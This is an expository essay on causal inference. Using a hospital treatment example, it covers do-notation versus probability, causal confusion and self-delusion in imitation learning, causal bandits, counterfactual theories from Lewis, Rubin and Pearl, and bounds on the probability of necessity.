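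In the hospital example, their method uses two sets of variables. S, T and R describe the patients in the files, while S*, T* and R* describe patients in an imagined hospital where everyone receives treatment. The researcher assumes that severity has the same distribution in both hospitals, that T* is always 1, and that the probability of recovery for a given severity and treatment is the same in both. The ordinary rules of probability then give a recovery rate of 0.70 in the imagined hospital, the same as before, without a do-operator. On this view, do(T=1) is an abbreviation for the second set of variables and the assumptions about it, and the do-calculus is a set of shortcuts that follow from probability theory and the definition of an intervention.

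*Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) made a similar argument before Mlodozeniec and colleagues did. It solves a series of standard causal problems with elementary probability, but acknowledges that Pearl's calculus helps to automate the work in large models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that joint distributions can describe situations that graphs handle badly. In one of their examples, a gambler rolls a die and draws that many cards, so the number of variables depends on chance. They also cite a 2024 result by Mossé and colleagues that causal questions can always be translated into purely probabilistic ones and are no harder to compute.

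Pearl's argument for a separate notation starts from the same assumptions about the imagined hospital. The probabilities of S, T and R do not imply that the probability of recovery given severity and treatment will stay the same when doctors treat everyone. A researcher could instead assume, without breaking the rules of probability, that the overall recovery rate of treated patients will stay at 0.58. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argues that each level of the causal hierarchy has its own kind of sentence, and that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Using different notation for P(r | t) and P(r | do(t)) makes them harder to confuse.

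Both sides agree that observed probabilities alone cannot answer causal questions. Gelman accepts that data analysis also needs substantive assumptions, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard the quarrel as primarily semantic. Pearl uses "statistical" for what follows from the distribution of the observed variables, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues use it for anything expressible in probability theory. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, support this reading by comparing three older frameworks, each of which contains a statement linking the observed world to the hypothetical one. In structural models, for instance, the statement is that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged. The two-hospital method needs the same link and expresses it as an equality between probabilities. The disagreement is therefore mostly about notation. Which notation leads to fewer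 mistakes is a factual question. Mlodozeniec and colleagues claim that probability is easier to learn, but they support this with argument and examples and do not test it on users.

The choice does matter when an effect is not identifiable. The do-calculus yields no formula for the files that lack severity. A Bayesian analyst, who starts from a prior (a probability distribution that expresses her beliefs before seeing the data), can still calculate an average effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that this does not require identifiability, though without it even unlimited data will generally leave her with some uncertainty unless her prior builds in restrictive assumptions. The average is useful if she has good reason to believe, say, that doctors treat the sickest patients first. But two analysts with different priors could settle on different effects anywhere between −0.56 and 0.44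 from the same unlimited supply of records, and someone who saw only one of their averages could not tell how much of it came from the records.

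## Systems that learn to act from recorded behaviour

Suppose the hospital gives its files to a computer system, which learns from them and then chooses treatments itself. The files contain treatment and recovery but not how ill each patient was, which the doctors could see when they decided but the system cannot. The system can make two mistakes, one about the effect of the treatment and one about what its own choices reveal.

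### Two errors in the hospital

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from a fixed log of actions and results, without trying anything itself. The simplest such system would compare the recorded recovery rates, 0.70 without treatment and 0.58 with it, and withhold treatment from everyone. The recovery rate would then be 0.55, lower than the 0.64 the doctors achieved and the 0.70 that treating everyone would have produced.

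The system corrects this mistake quickly only if it keeps new experience separate from the old records. The hospital's system expected a recovery rate of 0.70 and would soon see 0.55. But if it added its own untreated patients to the 500 in the files, it would keep withholding treatment until the combined rate fell below 0.58, which would take about 2,000 patients. Treating those patients would have produced about 300 more recoveries.

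A system might instead imitate the doctors. They treated half of all patients, so a system that has no data on severity treats a random half of its patients. The recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.625, slightly below the doctors' 0.64, because the system cannot prioritise severe cases.

The second mistake arises when the imitator interprets its own action as evidence about the patient. Suppose it has just chosen to treat a patient and now estimates how ill she is. In the files, 400 of the 500 treated patients were severely ill. If the imitator has learned this pattern and interprets its own choice like any other entry in the files, it concludes that she is severely ill with probability 0.8. The correct probability is 0.5, the share of severe cases in the whole hospital. A doctor's decision to treat is evidence of severity because severity influenced it, but nothing about this patient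 influenced the imitator's decision.

Repeated decisions make the error worse. Suppose that doctors decide afresh each day, treating severe cases with probability 0.8 and mild ones with probability 0.2. After treating a patient once, the mistaken imitator takes its own random choice as evidence that her case is severe. It therefore expects a doctor to treat her again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and copies that. After two days of treatment, that probability is about 0.76. If the imitator happens to withhold treatment on the first day, it becomes steadily more likely to keep withholding it.

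### Conditioning on observations, intervening on actions

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this second mistake a self-delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A system learns an exact model of the expert's behaviour but does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. In every record the opened box contained the prize, so if the system then conditions on its own choice, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true probability is one half.

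Unlike the first mistake, this one occurs even though the system's model of the expert is perfectly accurate. Better estimates of the effects of actions would not prevent it. Even evidential decision theory, which lets an agent treat its choices as evidence, would not justify this mistake, because a random choice carries no information about the boxes.

The remedy is to condition on observations as usual but to treat the system's own past actions as interventions. For severity s, treatment t and recovery r, the two ways of updating are

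- conditioning on the action: P(s | t, r) ∝ P(s) P(t | s) P(r | s, t)
- intervening on the action: P(s | do(t), r) ∝ P(s) P(r | s, t)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The second formula omits P(t | s), the factor that describes how doctors choose. Suppose the system treats a patient and she does not recover. Conditioning gives a probability of 0.95 that she was severely ill, while intervening gives 0.83. The system still learns from the outcome, since severely ill patients recover less often, but it learns nothing from having chosen the treatment.

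Ortega and colleagues compared the two methods on a five-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The best option paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert being imitated chose the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of 20 rounds each, the conditioning system settled on a wrong option twice, and in one of those runs it chose that option 19 times. The intervening system tried more options at first and ended up mostly choosing the best one in all three runs. These runs illustrate the mechanism, but they are too few and too short to show how often it causes trouble.

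A system can learn to make the correct update during training if an expert is available. The system predicts what the expert would do and then acts on its own prediction. The expert knows the hidden facts and reveals what the right action would have been at that point, and the training procedure penalises the system for giving that action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. For observations, the system learns to predict what actually happens.

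Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert. Once the system's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the record no longer shows what would have happened. Another record may begin with the system's action, but it may come from a patient whose illness was more or less severe. Ortega and colleagues concluded that this problem would remain even if the records contained every possible sequence of events, and in 2021 they regarded it as open. A solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

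They extended the argument to language models, which learn from text written by people who knew things the text leaves out. When a model writes down a guess, the guess becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. The model may then treat the guess as if someone who knew the fact had written it. This matters less when the rest of the conversation reveals more. If the user has already supplied the relevant facts, the model's own words add little information, just as a hospital system that had data on severity would not need to infer it from treatment.

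### Causal confusion

Extra information can also do harm. Suppose nurses open a monitoring chart whenever a doctor decides to treat a patient, and the patient files include these charts. A system trained on the files to imitate doctors could match their recorded decisions perfectly by treating exactly those patients who have a chart. But when the system makes the decisions itself, it has to decide before any chart is opened, so it treats nobody.

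De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified this problem in behavioural cloning, which trains a system to predict an expert's action from what the system observes. In their main example, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A system that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the recorded braking very well but fails on the road. If the dashboard is hidden, the system has to attend to pedestrians instead. De Haan and colleagues call the failure causal misidentification, though later writers usually call it causal confusion.

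"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes experiments on five control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In one version of each task, the system could also see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Experts often repeat actions, so seeing the previous one helped to predict the next. All the systems predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. When they acted for themselves, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra information improved prediction but lowered the score.

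De Haan and colleagues added this misleading variable deliberately, but they also cited earlier results from driving in a realistic video game. A system that saw the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that did not, but drove worse. It averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and 2.94 human interventions against 1.30, although the counts varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this reliance on the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion in systems that see a history.

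De Haan and colleagues proposed a fix that uses a small number of experiments. With n input features, there are 2ⁿ sets of features that the expert might be responding to. They trained one network to imitate the expert using any of these sets, then let it act with different sets and recorded the total reward. On the hill and hopping tasks, tens of trials were enough to find the features that the expert used. Besides the demonstrations, the method needs either rewards or further answers from the expert, and the answers did not help in the Atari games. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both requirements by varying the state in which each run starts, but demonstrates this only on two simple control systems.

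### When imitation can succeed

Causal confusion comes from inputs that the expert did not use. An imitator may also lack inputs that the expert did use, and then even perfect copying may not be enough. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film highway traffic from above. The recordings show each car's position and speed, but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers also watch. In a simplified model where each variable has two values, the drivers always choose correctly. An imitator that makes each choice with the same frequency as the drivers in every recorded situation is correct only half the time, because it cannot tell when each choice is appropriate.

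Zhang and colleagues found a condition on the causal graph that determines whether imitation can work. A set of variables Z must satisfy the back-door criterion by blocking the back-door paths between action and reward, and the imitator must be able to observe every variable in Z before acting. If such a set exists, choosing each action as often as the expert does for each value of Z gives the expert's distribution of rewards in every model with that graph. If no such set exists, the graph alone does not guarantee this result for any policy. In the hospital, the back-door path runs through severity, so a system that cannot see severity has no such guarantee. If doctors decided using only a nurse's triage score, a system that saw the score could match their recovery rate by copying them, even if nobody had recorded severity or recovery.

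Matching an expert and estimating an effect are therefore different problems. In the triage example, a system can match the doctors without recovery data, but nobody could estimate the effect of treatment without that data. Conversely, in the earlier front-door example, where the hospital had lost its severity records, the effect of prescribing is identifiable, but the graph alone does not guarantee that any policy can match the doctors.

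A match can still be possible, depending on the actual figures. In that example, the doctors' overall recovery rate is 0.637, while prescribing to everyone gives 0.685 and to nobody 0.565. A system that prescribes at random to 60% of patients therefore matches the doctors' rate, since 0.565 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.637, whereas copying their prescribing frequency of 50% gives 0.625. Zhang and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds such policies. It can work even when nobody recorded the reward, provided that the action affects the reward only through a recorded variable.

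They also tested the graphical condition on a modified version of the highway data, in which the imitator could see a car in the next lane braking. The braking was a collider, influenced both by the unseen tail light and by weather that also affected the reward. The differences in probability between the expert's distribution of rewards and the imitator's summed to 0.0018 when the imitator ignored the braking and 0.2937 when it used it.

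These tests involved a single decision. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applied a version of the condition for sequences of decisions to simulated robots that walk through mazes for up to 2,000 steps. In the ant mazes, the expert could see which way its four-legged robot was facing. The imitators instead had a compass that a hidden wind disturbed. In the humanoid mazes, tremors disturbed a vibration sensor in the same way. Some imitators used every sensor, and others used only those the causal graph allowed, which excluded the disturbed one. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal after the wind or tremors had changed.

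| Maze | Expert | Cloning, all sensors | Cloning, allowed sensors | Best method, allowed sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Three more sophisticated methods also scored zero in both ant mazes when they used every sensor. When the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the imitators with the compass did about as well as those without it, and sometimes better, so testing under those conditions would not have revealed the problem.

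The results confirm the earlier findings on harder tasks, but choosing the right inputs was not enough in the longer tasks, because small cloning errors accumulated until the robot reached places the expert had never visited. The best methods also learned from the robot's own attempts. In the largest humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeded, and the advantage of the causal methods nearly disappeared. Tagor and colleagues designed the disturbances and gave the imitators the correct causal graph, so the experiment shows that knowing which sensor to ignore helps, but not how a robot's designers would identify that sensor.

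Some disturbances affect the expert's actions although neither the expert nor the imitator can see them. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, allow for both such noise and information that only the expert has. They use earlier parts of each recording as instruments, which are variables related to the imitator's inputs but not to the noise. Their method did better than earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks.

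### Learning to experiment from records

Unlike hospital files, which describe ordinary practice, some records describe experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to experiment by imitating someone who experiments. In each episode they created a new causal graph with five variables, A to E. An expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make one particular variable as large as possible. The system learned only by predicting the expert's actions.

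In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D, and the system had to discover this through its own experiments. Its reward was close to the best possible. Its choices matched the optimal policy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value. In a second test with ten variables, of which five mattered in any episode, the system learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

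Lampinen and colleagues then gave a similar task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. The model was not told which property mattered, but it could change an object's features to test each possibility. It saw four worked examples in which only two of the properties ever mattered, and then faced a case that depended on the third. It solved such cases only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Chinchilla dates from the early 2020s, so its need for explanations is weak evidence about current models.

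These results appear to conflict with Pearl's claim that a system that only fits observed data can never go beyond association. Lampinen and colleagues reply that data a system receives passively need not be observational. Experimental results are still experimental when someone reads about them in a paper, and much of the text on the internet describes people trying things and explaining what happened. The system could also intervene during the test, and follow-up experiments confirmed that observing alone was not enough.

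The results are also compatible with the warning by Ortega and colleagues. The expert in the five-variable task began without knowing the graph and learned it from experiments whose results were in the record. Unlike the hospital's doctors, it had no hidden knowledge guiding its choices, so the imitator could safely learn from the whole record. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect systems with some active training to develop more robust strategies. Their graphs were also small and had no cycles.

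### What a causal graph saves a learner that can experiment

A system that is allowed to experiment could settle the hospital's question by tossing a coin to decide whether to treat each patient. But if 200 patients go untreated during the trial, about 30 fewer will recover than if all 200 had been treated. This loss, compared with always taking the best action, is called regret, and it grows with the number of inferior options the system has to try.

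That number can be large. If a system can set each of n two-valued variables to 0 or 1 or leave it alone, it has 3ⁿ possible actions, which is 59,049 for ten variables. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim showed in 2018 and 2019 how a causal graph can rule out many of them in advance. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) explains the method with a graph X₁ → X₂ → Y, in which a hidden factor influences both X₂ and the reward Y. The system has nine possible actions: do nothing, set X₁ (two ways), set X₂ (two ways), or set both (four ways).

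- Once the system sets X₂, changing X₁ has no further effect on Y. Setting both variables is therefore equivalent to setting X₂ alone, which leaves five actions.
- If the system does nothing, X₁ takes each of its values some of the time, and the expected reward is an average of the rewards from setting X₁ to 0 and to 1. An average cannot exceed the larger of the two, so doing nothing is never the best choice. This leaves four actions.

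The system must still try setting each variable separately, because controlling X₂ is not always best, even though X₂ acts on the reward directly. Suppose X₁ is a guideline, X₂ is treatment, and the hidden factor is the doctors' knowledge of which patients will respond. A good guideline makes use of that knowledge, which would be overridden if the system set treatment directly. In Park and Lee's numerical example, setting X₁ to 1 produces the reward every time, whereas setting X₂ to either value produces it half the time. A system that always set both variables would never discover that the best action is to set X₁ to 1 and leave X₂ alone.

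At least one best action is sure to remain, whatever the strengths of the influences, but only if the graph is correct. If X₁ also affected Y directly, setting both variables could be better than any of the four remaining actions. Park and Lee extend the method to cases where observational data have narrowed the possibilities to a class of graphs. They keep every set of variables that could be the best one to control in at least one of those graphs. They also use data from other environments to set limits on how good an action could be. A system can then skip an action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit, provided the limits are valid for the environment where the system acts.

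## Counterfactuals and the limits of what data can say about them

A well-designed experiment can show how many patients would recover with and without treatment, but it generally cannot show whether a particular patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between these two questions with a bet. A player wins $10,000 if she correctly predicts a coin toss. She guesses heads and loses. Guessing heads rather than tails has no effect on a player's average winnings, so in that sense her choice made no difference. But since she lost, the coin must have landed tails, and she would have won $10,000 by guessing tails.

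### Nearest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 explained counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A happens. Lewis believed other possible worlds are as real and concrete as our own. Most contemporary philosophers use the framework without accepting this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

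Markus sets out Lewis's two assumptions about similarity in *Electronic Supplementary Material to Accompany Causal Effects and Counterfactual Conditionals*. The first is that similarity puts all worlds in a consistent order, with ties allowed. The second is that no world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself. It follows from the second that if A actually happened, the nearest world where A happens is our own, so the counterfactual "if A, then C" is true exactly when C happened too. Stalnaker also assumed that there is always a single nearest world where A happens, which means that either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" must be true. Lewis thought that both could be false.

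The philosopher Kit Fine objected in 1975 that judging counterfactuals by how similar possible worlds are to ours gives the wrong answers. Most people accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a faulty wire stops the signal seems far more like ours than a world destroyed by war.

Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity that matter. The most important is avoiding large violations of our laws of nature, then matching our history exactly for as long as possible, then avoiding small violations. In the nearest world where Nixon presses the button, history is the same as ours until shortly beforehand. Then a small violation, or "miracle", such as a few neurons firing differently, makes him press it, and the ordinary laws lead to war. A second small miracle could stop the signal, but pressing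 the button would already have left fingerprints, a click on a tape and light travelling into space, and it would take a large miracle to remove every trace and make the two histories match again.

The ranking also makes most backtracking counterfactuals false. Backtracking means reasoning from a supposed event to a change in its causes, as in "if doctors had not treated her, she would have been less ill". Pruss (2003) explains in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* that Lewis wanted this difference between past and future to follow from facts about our world and its laws.

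Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis of counterfactuals does not explain why the future depends on the present in a way the past does not. Suppose someone cracks an egg into a hot pan. If we take the state of the world five minutes later, change the positions of a few molecules and run the laws of physics backwards, the egg almost certainly won't return to its shell, because the change has destroyed the exact coordination of molecules this would require. So one small miracle, meaning a local violation of our laws, is enough to give a world with the same future as ours but a past in which nobody cracked the egg.

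### Potential outcomes

Statisticians developed an account that needs no measure of similarity. It began with Neyman's table of potential crop yields, and Donald Rubin extended it in 1974 from experiments to observational data. Each patient has two potential outcomes: R(1), whether she recovers with treatment, and R(0), whether she recovers without it. The treatment's causal effect on her is R(1) − R(0).

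Two assumptions connect these quantities to the hospital's files. The first, consistency, is that a treated patient's recorded outcome is her R(1) and an untreated patient's is her R(0). This would fail if "treatment" covered different doses. The second is that one patient's outcome does not depend on who else receives treatment. This often fails for vaccines, because vaccinating one person can protect another.

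Nobody can observe both of a patient's potential outcomes, a limit that the statistician Paul Holland named the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. In a randomised trial, a coin toss unrelated to the potential outcomes decides who is treated, so researchers can estimate the average of R(1) from the treated group and the average of R(0) from the untreated group. But they cannot tell which values of R(1) and R(0) belong to the same patient. Treating a patient on one occasion and not on another would not solve the problem either, because her condition may have changed in between. Markus notes that Rubin's framework counts one person at two different times as two units.

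### Inferring, intervening and predicting

A structural causal model can be used to calculate counterfactuals. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) introduces the method with a well-known pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy. Most people accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The first sentence takes Kennedy's death as known, while the second changes what Oswald did and leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

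Pearl writes Yₓ(u) for the value Y would have had if X had been x, when the background terms have the values u. To find it, we intervene to set X to x and solve the remaining equations. We usually don't know u, so the full procedure has three steps.

Suppose a severely ill patient received the treatment and recovered. Suppose also that the background term U_R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 for severely ill patients. They recover with treatment if U_R is below 0.5 and without treatment if it is below 0.3. These assumptions match the hospital's recovery rates for severe cases, which are 0.5 with treatment and 0.3 without.

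1. **Abduction:** use the evidence to update the background terms. She recovered with treatment, so her U_R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for treatment with T = 0.
3. **Prediction:** solve the changed model. She recovers if U_R is below 0.3, which has probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The probability that she would not have recovered without treatment is therefore 0.4. Suppose instead that an untreated severe patient recovers when U_R is above 0.7 rather than below 0.3. The recovery rate without treatment is still 0.3, but nobody who recovers with treatment would recover without it, so that probability is now 1. The two models predict the same results for every experiment on severely ill patients but give different probabilities for this patient. This is an example of the gap between interventions and counterfactuals that the causal hierarchy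 theorem describes.

Pearl sees it as an advantage that his method relies on mechanisms and needs no measure of similarity between worlds. In the Nixon example, setting the button to "pressed" leaves the equation for the wire unchanged, so a working wire carries the signal. This avoids Fine's objection, but the modeller must already know which mechanisms exist and how they work.

### Do the three accounts agree?

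David Galles and Pearl claimed in 1998 that structural models without feedback place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's theory. In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011), Halpern found their argument flawed but proved a version of the claim. For every structural model without feedback, some system of worlds ordered by closeness makes the same counterfactuals true, and the converse holds for a suitable class of such systems. The result covers only counterfactuals whose "if" clause sets particular variables to particular values, so it excludes clauses containing "or".

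The match breaks down for some models with cycles, even when every intervention has exactly one result. Halpern's counterexample amounts to three lamps in a ring, where each lamp is on if and only if the one before it is on and the one after it is off. All three are off. Solving the equations shows that

- switching on lamp 1 would turn on lamp 2 and leave lamp 3 off
- switching on lamp 2 would turn on lamp 3 and leave lamp 1 off
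- switching on lamp 3 would turn on lamp 1 and leave lamp 2 off.

No ordering of worlds makes all three statements true. Consider a nearest world in which at least one lamp is on, and suppose lamp 1 is on there. It is then also a nearest world in which lamp 1 is on, so by the first statement lamp 2 is on and lamp 3 is off. But then it is also a nearest world in which lamp 2 is on, so by the second statement lamp 3 is on, which is a contradiction. Starting with lamp 2 or lamp 3 leads to the same contradiction.

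Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside one of Lewis's axioms, which involves "or" and so could not be expressed in their language. That axiom is still needed to prove that the three statements cannot all be true, even though none of them contains "or". Halpern knew of no interesting real situation that required a model of this kind, so the counterexample limits the general claim but casts little doubt on ordinary uses of either theory.

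A structural model determines every potential outcome. Wang and colleagues show that we can also build a structural model from potential outcomes, by letting a patient's background term be the list of her potential outcomes and letting the equation for recovery select the entry that matches her treatment.

Even so, the same notation can represent different questions. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, imagines two analysts studying whether gender affects how an employer scores job applicants. To put numbers on the example, suppose men have 3 more points of relevant experience because of earlier inequality, each point of experience raises the score by 1, and the employer also adds 1 point for being a man. One analyst intervenes on gender in the structural model, which lets experience change too, and finds an effect of 4 points.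 The other assumes potential outcomes are independent of gender among applicants with equal experience, and finds an effect of 1 point.

The first figure is the total effect of gender on the score, and the second is its direct effect. De Lara shows that the two methods generally agree only if the treatment does not influence the variables the analyst adjusts for. This result is more a warning about assumptions than evidence that the frameworks conflict. If the second analyst's potential outcomes had included the effect of gender on experience, her independence assumption would have been false.

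Markus (2021), in *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, argues that translations like these establish only a weak equivalence, because the theories still mean different things even when one can be expressed in the other's notation. Lewis wanted to define causation in terms of counterfactuals, so his account of counterfactuals could not rely on causes. Pearl starts with causal mechanisms and derives counterfactuals from them. Rubin treats potential outcomes as properties of actual patients and does not require a model of what produces those outcomes.

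In *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, Weinberger (2022) accepts that Lewis and Pearl have different theories but rejects the argument about Rubin and Pearl. He compares their frameworks by whether each can describe every situation that the other can, and he thinks Markus's examples don't show that either fails this test. He attributes the remaining differences to modelling choices. For example, a job programme may help people who volunteer for it but cause resentment among people forced to join. Pearl's approach requires a model of what the programme does in general, whereas a researcher using potential outcomes can limit her claims to the voluntary programme she studied. For the hospital, Weinberger's test seems more useful, because the two frameworks give the same answers about a patient when they start from the same assumptions.

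### When modus ponens fails

Modus ponens is the rule that from "A" and "if A, then B" we may infer "B". R. A. Briggs showed in 2012 that the rule fails in a natural extension of structural counterfactuals, which allows one counterfactual to appear inside another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy demonstrates this with the controls of a gas grill, but a simple version of the hospital works too. Suppose that a patient takes a drug if and only if a doctor prescribes it, and recovers if and only if she takes it. The doctor prescribed the drug, and the patient took it and recovered. Consider two claims:

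- If she had taken the drug, then if the doctor had not prescribed it, she would have recovered.
- If the doctor had not prescribed the drug, she would have recovered.

To evaluate the first claim, we intervene to make her take the drug, which cuts the link between prescribing and taking. She then recovers even without the prescription, so the first claim is true. She did take the drug, so by modus ponens the second claim should also be true. But when we evaluate the second claim, we leave the link intact. Without a prescription she would not have taken the drug or recovered, so the second claim is false.

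This cannot happen in Lewis's theory. She actually took the drug, so the nearest world in which she takes it is our own, and supposing that she takes it changes nothing. A structural counterfactual, by contrast, always involves an intervention, even when the supposition is already true.

Logically equivalent suppositions can also give different results. "If the doctor had not prescribed the drug, the patient would not have recovered" is true. Adding "and she had either taken it or not taken it" to the supposition contributes no information, but Briggs's rules then require us to consider an intervention that makes her take the drug. She recovers in that case, so the longer claim is false. For suppositions containing "or", *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger, 2023) instead averages the probability of the result over the relevant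 interventions.

Some philosophers have tried to explain or avoid the failure of modus ponens. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* explores replacing Lewis's interpretation with one based on work by Vann McGee, who questioned modus ponens in 1985. In *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, Fisher (2017) responds to Briggs's example and offers other counterexamples to theories that rely only on interventions. The failure does not affect simple claims about patients. If a patient received treatment, and the model implies that she would have recovered with treatment, then she did recover.

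### Changing the past instead of the mechanism

A doctor might say to a patient, "If I hadn't treated you, it would have been because you were less ill." This is a backtracking counterfactual, and it makes sense as an explanation of the decision. The intervention do(T=0) removes the influence of severity on treatment, so it cannot express this counterfactual.

Formal accounts of backtracking, including one that Eric Hiddleston published in 2005, keep the causal laws fixed and trace the difference back to earlier conditions. In a structural model, this means leaving every equation unchanged and supposing that the background terms had different values. The difficulty is deciding which terms to change. In a simple example that ignores the patient's actual outcome, doctors treated a severely ill patient. Treatment depends on severity and on the background term U_T, so a change in either could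 have led the doctors to withhold it.

- If only U_T had been different, for example because another doctor was on duty, she would still have been severely ill. Her chance of recovery would have been 0.3, the same as under an intervention.
- If all the background terms could have been different, with their usual probabilities, she would have resembled a typical untreated patient. She would have been severely ill with probability 0.2, and her chance of recovery would have been 0.70.

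A rule that gave these possibilities equal weight would put her chance at 0.5. A backtracking account therefore needs a rule for how closely the imagined background terms must resemble the actual ones. This brings back the problem of similarity that Pearl's method avoids, and neither the files nor a trial can determine the rule.

### The probability of necessity

Suppose the hospital runs a large randomised trial with its usual mix of patients, half severe and half mild. In the trial, 70% of patients recover with treatment and 55% without it. Among those who received treatment and recovered, what share would not have recovered otherwise? Pearl calls this the probability of necessity:

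P(R(0) = 0 | T = 1, R = 1).

Each patient belongs to one of four types, depending on what would happen with and without treatment. The trial determines the totals but not the number of patients of each type. The table shows the two extreme possibilities for every 1,000 patients.

| Type of patient | Fewest need treatment | Most need treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 550 | 250 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 150 | 450 |
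| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 300 |
| Does not recover either way | 300 | 0 |

In both columns, 700 patients recover if everyone receives treatment and 550 if no one does. The number who recover only with treatment cannot be below 150, the difference between these totals. It cannot be above 450, the number who don't recover without treatment. Dividing by the 700 who recover with treatment gives the limits:

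- lowest: (0.70 − 0.55) / 0.70 = 0.21
- highest: 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64

A larger trial would measure the rates of 0.70 and 0.55 more precisely, but the calculation already treats both as exact. The missing information is how the two outcomes are paired within each patient, and a larger trial would still observe only one outcome per patient.

Recording severity narrows the range. Of 500 severe patients, 250 recover with treatment and 150 without it, so between 100 and 250 recover only with treatment. Of 500 mild patients, 450 recover with treatment and 400 without it, so between 50 and 100 recover only with treatment. The total is between 150 and 350, which puts the probability of necessity between 0.21 and 0.50. The upper limit falls because only 100 of the mild patients fail to recover without treatment, so at most 100 of them can recover only with treatment.

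Knowing an individual patient's severity is even more informative. The probability is between 0.40 and 1 if her case was severe, and between 0.11 and 0.22 if it was mild. The two models of the severely ill patient in the three-step calculation correspond to the two ends of the first range.

The answer also depends on how the hospital selected patients for treatment. In the original files, doctors treated mainly severe cases, and 200 severe and 90 mild patients recovered after treatment. The ranges for each group imply that between 90 and 220 of these 290 patients needed the treatment. For a patient drawn from these files, whose severity we don't know, the probability is between 0.31 and 0.76.

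If we assume that the treatment never prevents anyone from recovering, the probability of necessity in the trial is exactly 0.21. A trial could refute this assumption by finding a group of patients whose recovery rate falls with treatment, but no trial could confirm it, because a group that benefits on average may still include people whom the treatment harms.

### Can we do without counterfactuals?

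The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal inference should avoid counterfactual claims. The two models of the severely ill patient in the three-step calculation predict the same results for every trial, so no trial can show which is right. Dawid also objected to assuming that a treated patient has a definite outcome without treatment. If recovery depends partly on chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened to her. Lewis's theory allows for this, since "she would have recovered" and "she would not have recovered" can both be false. Potential outcomes and structural models with fixed background terms assume a definite outcome.

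Dawid proposed a framework that, as Wang and colleagues describe it, relates decisions, observations and consequences through conditional independence and makes no reference to unobservable counterfactuals. His strongest point is that decisions don't seem to need them. Pearl himself recommends choosing the action x with the highest expected utility,

EU(x) = Σ P(Yₓ = y) U(y), summed over y,

where U(y) is the utility of outcome y. The formula considers one action at a time and never asks how a patient's outcomes under two actions are related. If the hospital wants as many recoveries as possible and the treatment has no other costs, it should treat everyone, whichever column is correct.

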